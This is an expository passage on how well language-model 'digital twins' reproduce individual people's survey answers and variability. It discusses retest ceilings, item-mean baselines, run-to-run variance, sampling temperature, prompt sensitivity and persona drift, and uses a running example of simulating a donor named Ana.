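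Researchers often use the retest figure as a ceiling on accuracy, but a simulator can exceed it. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time. Two of their answers then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A faithful simulator, which also says yes 90% of the time, would match their answers 82% of the time, while one that always says yes would match them 90% of the time. Scoring simulators on accuracy therefore favors those that remove a person's variation. That does no harm under the mode rule, which needs only the person's usual answer, but it would make the probabilities wrong under the sampling rule.

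### How much the average answer explains

A simulation of this kind is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building twins of 2,058 Americans, who each answered about 500 questions over three surveys. A fourth survey repeated 88 of the questions to see how consistently people answered. The twins predicted people's answers with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 81.7% for people's own repeated answers and 59.2% for random guessing, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. On some questions, all the twins gave the same answer. For example, every twin chose the safer of two lotteries in a problem that split the real participants.

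*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies of people from the same group, covering 164 outcomes. Twins built from a person's full record had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model given no personal information. For a typical outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers was only 0.20. The twins' answers were also less spread out than the people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

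*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how accuracy can be close to the retest figure when the correlation is only 0.20. It splits each answer into the average for that question and the person's deviation from that average. On the Twin-2K-500 data, predicting each question's average for every person reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the twins reached 89.0%. Most of the twins' apparent success came from predicting how people in general answer.

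Ahn and colleagues then used the repeated answers to split the deviations again. About 61.2% of their variance was stable, and 38.8% changed between the two occasions, which were typically four weeks apart. If the changes are unrelated to the predictions, no predictor can explain more than 61.2% of the variance. The twins explained 5.3%.

Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this part, while the twins recovered about 10%. Ana's view of hospitals and forests is also specific to the question, and she hasn't answered it before.

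The records contain more information than the twins used. A simple regression on the same records explained 15.4% of the variance in the deviations, though unlike the twins, it could learn from other participants' answers to each question.

Training the model further on human answers didn't solve the problem. In the data from the 19 studies, it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the question-specific variation they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the total variance. Like the half-strength simulator, the retrained twins had nearly the right amount of variation, but little of it came from the people they were imitating.

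The newest results from Park and colleagues are more encouraging. Their best simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that had no personal information 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues had found that twins were closer to the impersonal model than to the people. The difference may come from a better model, the choice of questions, or both. Park's simulations predicted attitudes partly from other attitudes, while Peng's twins were tested on unfamiliar tasks. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that twins recovered far more about individuals on ten questions about government policy than on other questions.

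### Running the same simulation again

In all these comparisons, the spread of the twins' answers is the spread between people. Ana's hundred runs are repeated simulations of one person, and Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, tested repetition directly. They described 1,000 real participants in the European Social Survey to GPT-5-mini, using 31 details such as age, country and personal values. The model answered 15 questions as each person, three separate times. They wrote each answer as

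answer = average for the question + stable difference for that person + run-to-run variation

On average, 82.5% of the variance in the model's answers came from stable differences between the simulated people and 17.5% from differences between repeated answers. All three answers were the same in 58% of cases.

The run-to-run variance was about 0.10 of the variance in real people's answers. The 31 details left 0.81 of that variance unexplained, but most of this is presumably differences between people, so it doesn't show how much one person varies. In the retest data from Ahn and colleagues, the part that changed between occasions was 0.39 of the variance in people's answers, which suggests that a simulated person's answers varied about a quarter as much as a real person's. This comparison is rough because the questions, countries and models were all different, and the real people had weeks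 to change their minds.

Suchecki and Florès also found that the details in the prompt determined the model's answers much more than they determined people's. The variance explained by the details, as a fraction of the variance in human answers, was 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.19 for the participants. For a question about personal responsibility for climate change, one detail, caring for nature, accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in the model's answers. If Ana's file mentions that she loves birds, the simulated Ana might fund the forest nearly every time, even though the real Ana also worries about the hospital.

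A simulator can show the right amount of variation for the wrong reasons. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, invented 300 employees, wrote diaries of six working days for them, and had language models rate each employee's state of mind at the end of each day. For 26 of 34 models, the balance between differences among people and daily changes within a person matched published human figures. But the correlations between a day's events and the changes in someone's state were only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 to 0.70 in humans. Rating the same diary again gave almost the same result, so random error doesn't explain the weak correlations.

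People and models may also vary in different ways. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert with three families of language models. Each divided Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the divisions fell in much the same places, but the labels often began one step earlier or later. The models' labels began at the same places each time. The study had only one human reader, so it only hints at what a larger comparison might find.

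### Wording and temperature

A language model chooses each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1, so at a temperature close to 0 it almost always picks the most likely word.

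If a model has to answer with one word and gives "forest" a probability of 98% and "hospital" 2%, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these to 87.5% and 12.5%. The extra disagreement comes from the temperature setting, not from Ana. Temperature 1 isn't necessarily realistic either. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* reports a case in which repeated sampling at temperature 1 gave nearly identical judgments where people differed, because the model had put almost all its probability on one response.

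Developers can't use accuracy to choose the right temperature, because consistent answers score higher even when the person is inconsistent. Toubia and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 lowered their twins' accuracy slightly, from 71.7% to 71.2%, and Peng and colleagues got their best results at 0.

Prompt wording is a separate source of variation. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes research in which small changes to a prompt's format greatly changed how well simulated answers matched human ones. It also reports that when researchers reworded moral scenarios so that the meaning changed, people changed their judgments but the models gave nearly the same ratings. A simulated Ana could therefore react to formatting that the real Ana would ignore and miss a change in meaning that she would care about.

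The AI could try several simulators. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that different models rarely gave similar answers when they imitated the same security expert with the same prompt. If one model's Ana chose the hospital and another's chose the forest, at least one of the models would be wrong about her. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because it may arise from models simulating people in general in similar ways. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that the variance between models' answers was about 61% lower when they were told to simulate a human than under a neutral prompt.

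### What a proper test would need

To find out whether Ana's spread is real, researchers would have to ask real people the same questions repeatedly, repeat the simulation of each person, and compare the results. These studies supply parts of that test:

| | Repeated answers from the same people | Repeated simulations | Variation within a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Yes, after two weeks | Yes, to correct correlations | Not compared |
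| Toubia and colleagues | Yes, after a few weeks | No | Not compared |
| Peng and colleagues | No | No | Not measured |
| Ahn and colleagues | Yes, from Twin-2K-500 | No | Measured in people only |
| Suchecki and Florès | No | Yes, three times | Measured in simulations only |
| Vaid and Whillans | No, published figures | Six simulated days | Compared, but for invented people |

The comparison has to be made separately for each question. Suppose someone is evenly split on one yes/no question and always answers yes to another. A simulator that said yes about 85% of the time to both would have the same total variance but would be wrong about both questions.

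It also takes a lot of data. If someone says yes 60% of the time, the share of yeses in ten answers will typically miss that figure by about 15 percentage points, so even a perfect simulation would often look wrong on a single question. Researchers would have to combine many people and questions, and could then check whether the gap between people and their simulations was larger than the gap between two halves of the same people's answers. The kidney experiments would be a good place to start because they repeated their sessions. Researchers should give the simulator only what each person had said before the first session, because otherwise it could copy the answers.

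### A reflection that nobody can repeat

Researchers cannot check a simulated reflection that lasts for years by retesting the real Ana, because she can live through those years only once. Extrapolation also gives her knowledge and self-control that she may never have in real life. Even if she reflected for ten years with both and chose the forest, that single result would be consistent with a table that gave the forest 35% and with one that gave it 90%.

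Following many people to see what they choose may not show whether the spread comes from the person or from the simulator. Suppose researchers simulated a thousand donors, gave each a 40% chance of choosing the hospital, and found ten years later that 400 had done so. The forecasts would be right on average even if 400 of the donors were always going to choose the hospital and the other 600 never were. In that case, all the spread would come from the simulator, which couldn't tell the two groups apart.

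A model may also drift out of character over a long simulation, which a short one may not reveal. *Stable Personas* (2026) had language models play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms in 18-turn conversations. The models' answers to questionnaires about themselves stayed in character, but independent ratings of the conversations showed the stronger traits fading. If a simulated Ana slowly turned into the model's default character, all her runs could reach the same conclusion, and the AI might wrongly attribute the agreement to reflection. To check for this, the AI could simulate someone very different from Ana. If those runs reached the same conclusion too, it would have reason to suspect drift, although anyone who believes that all rational people converge would expect the same result.

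The AI can at least test its simulations of short reflections. It could ask Ana to spend a weekend reading about the three projects, simulate that weekend many times beforehand, and then compare its forecast with her actual conclusion and reasons. If its forecasts were often wrong over several such weekends, it would have good reason to distrust its simulation of the next ten years. Even if they were right, it would still have to guess how quickly errors grow as the simulated period gets longer.
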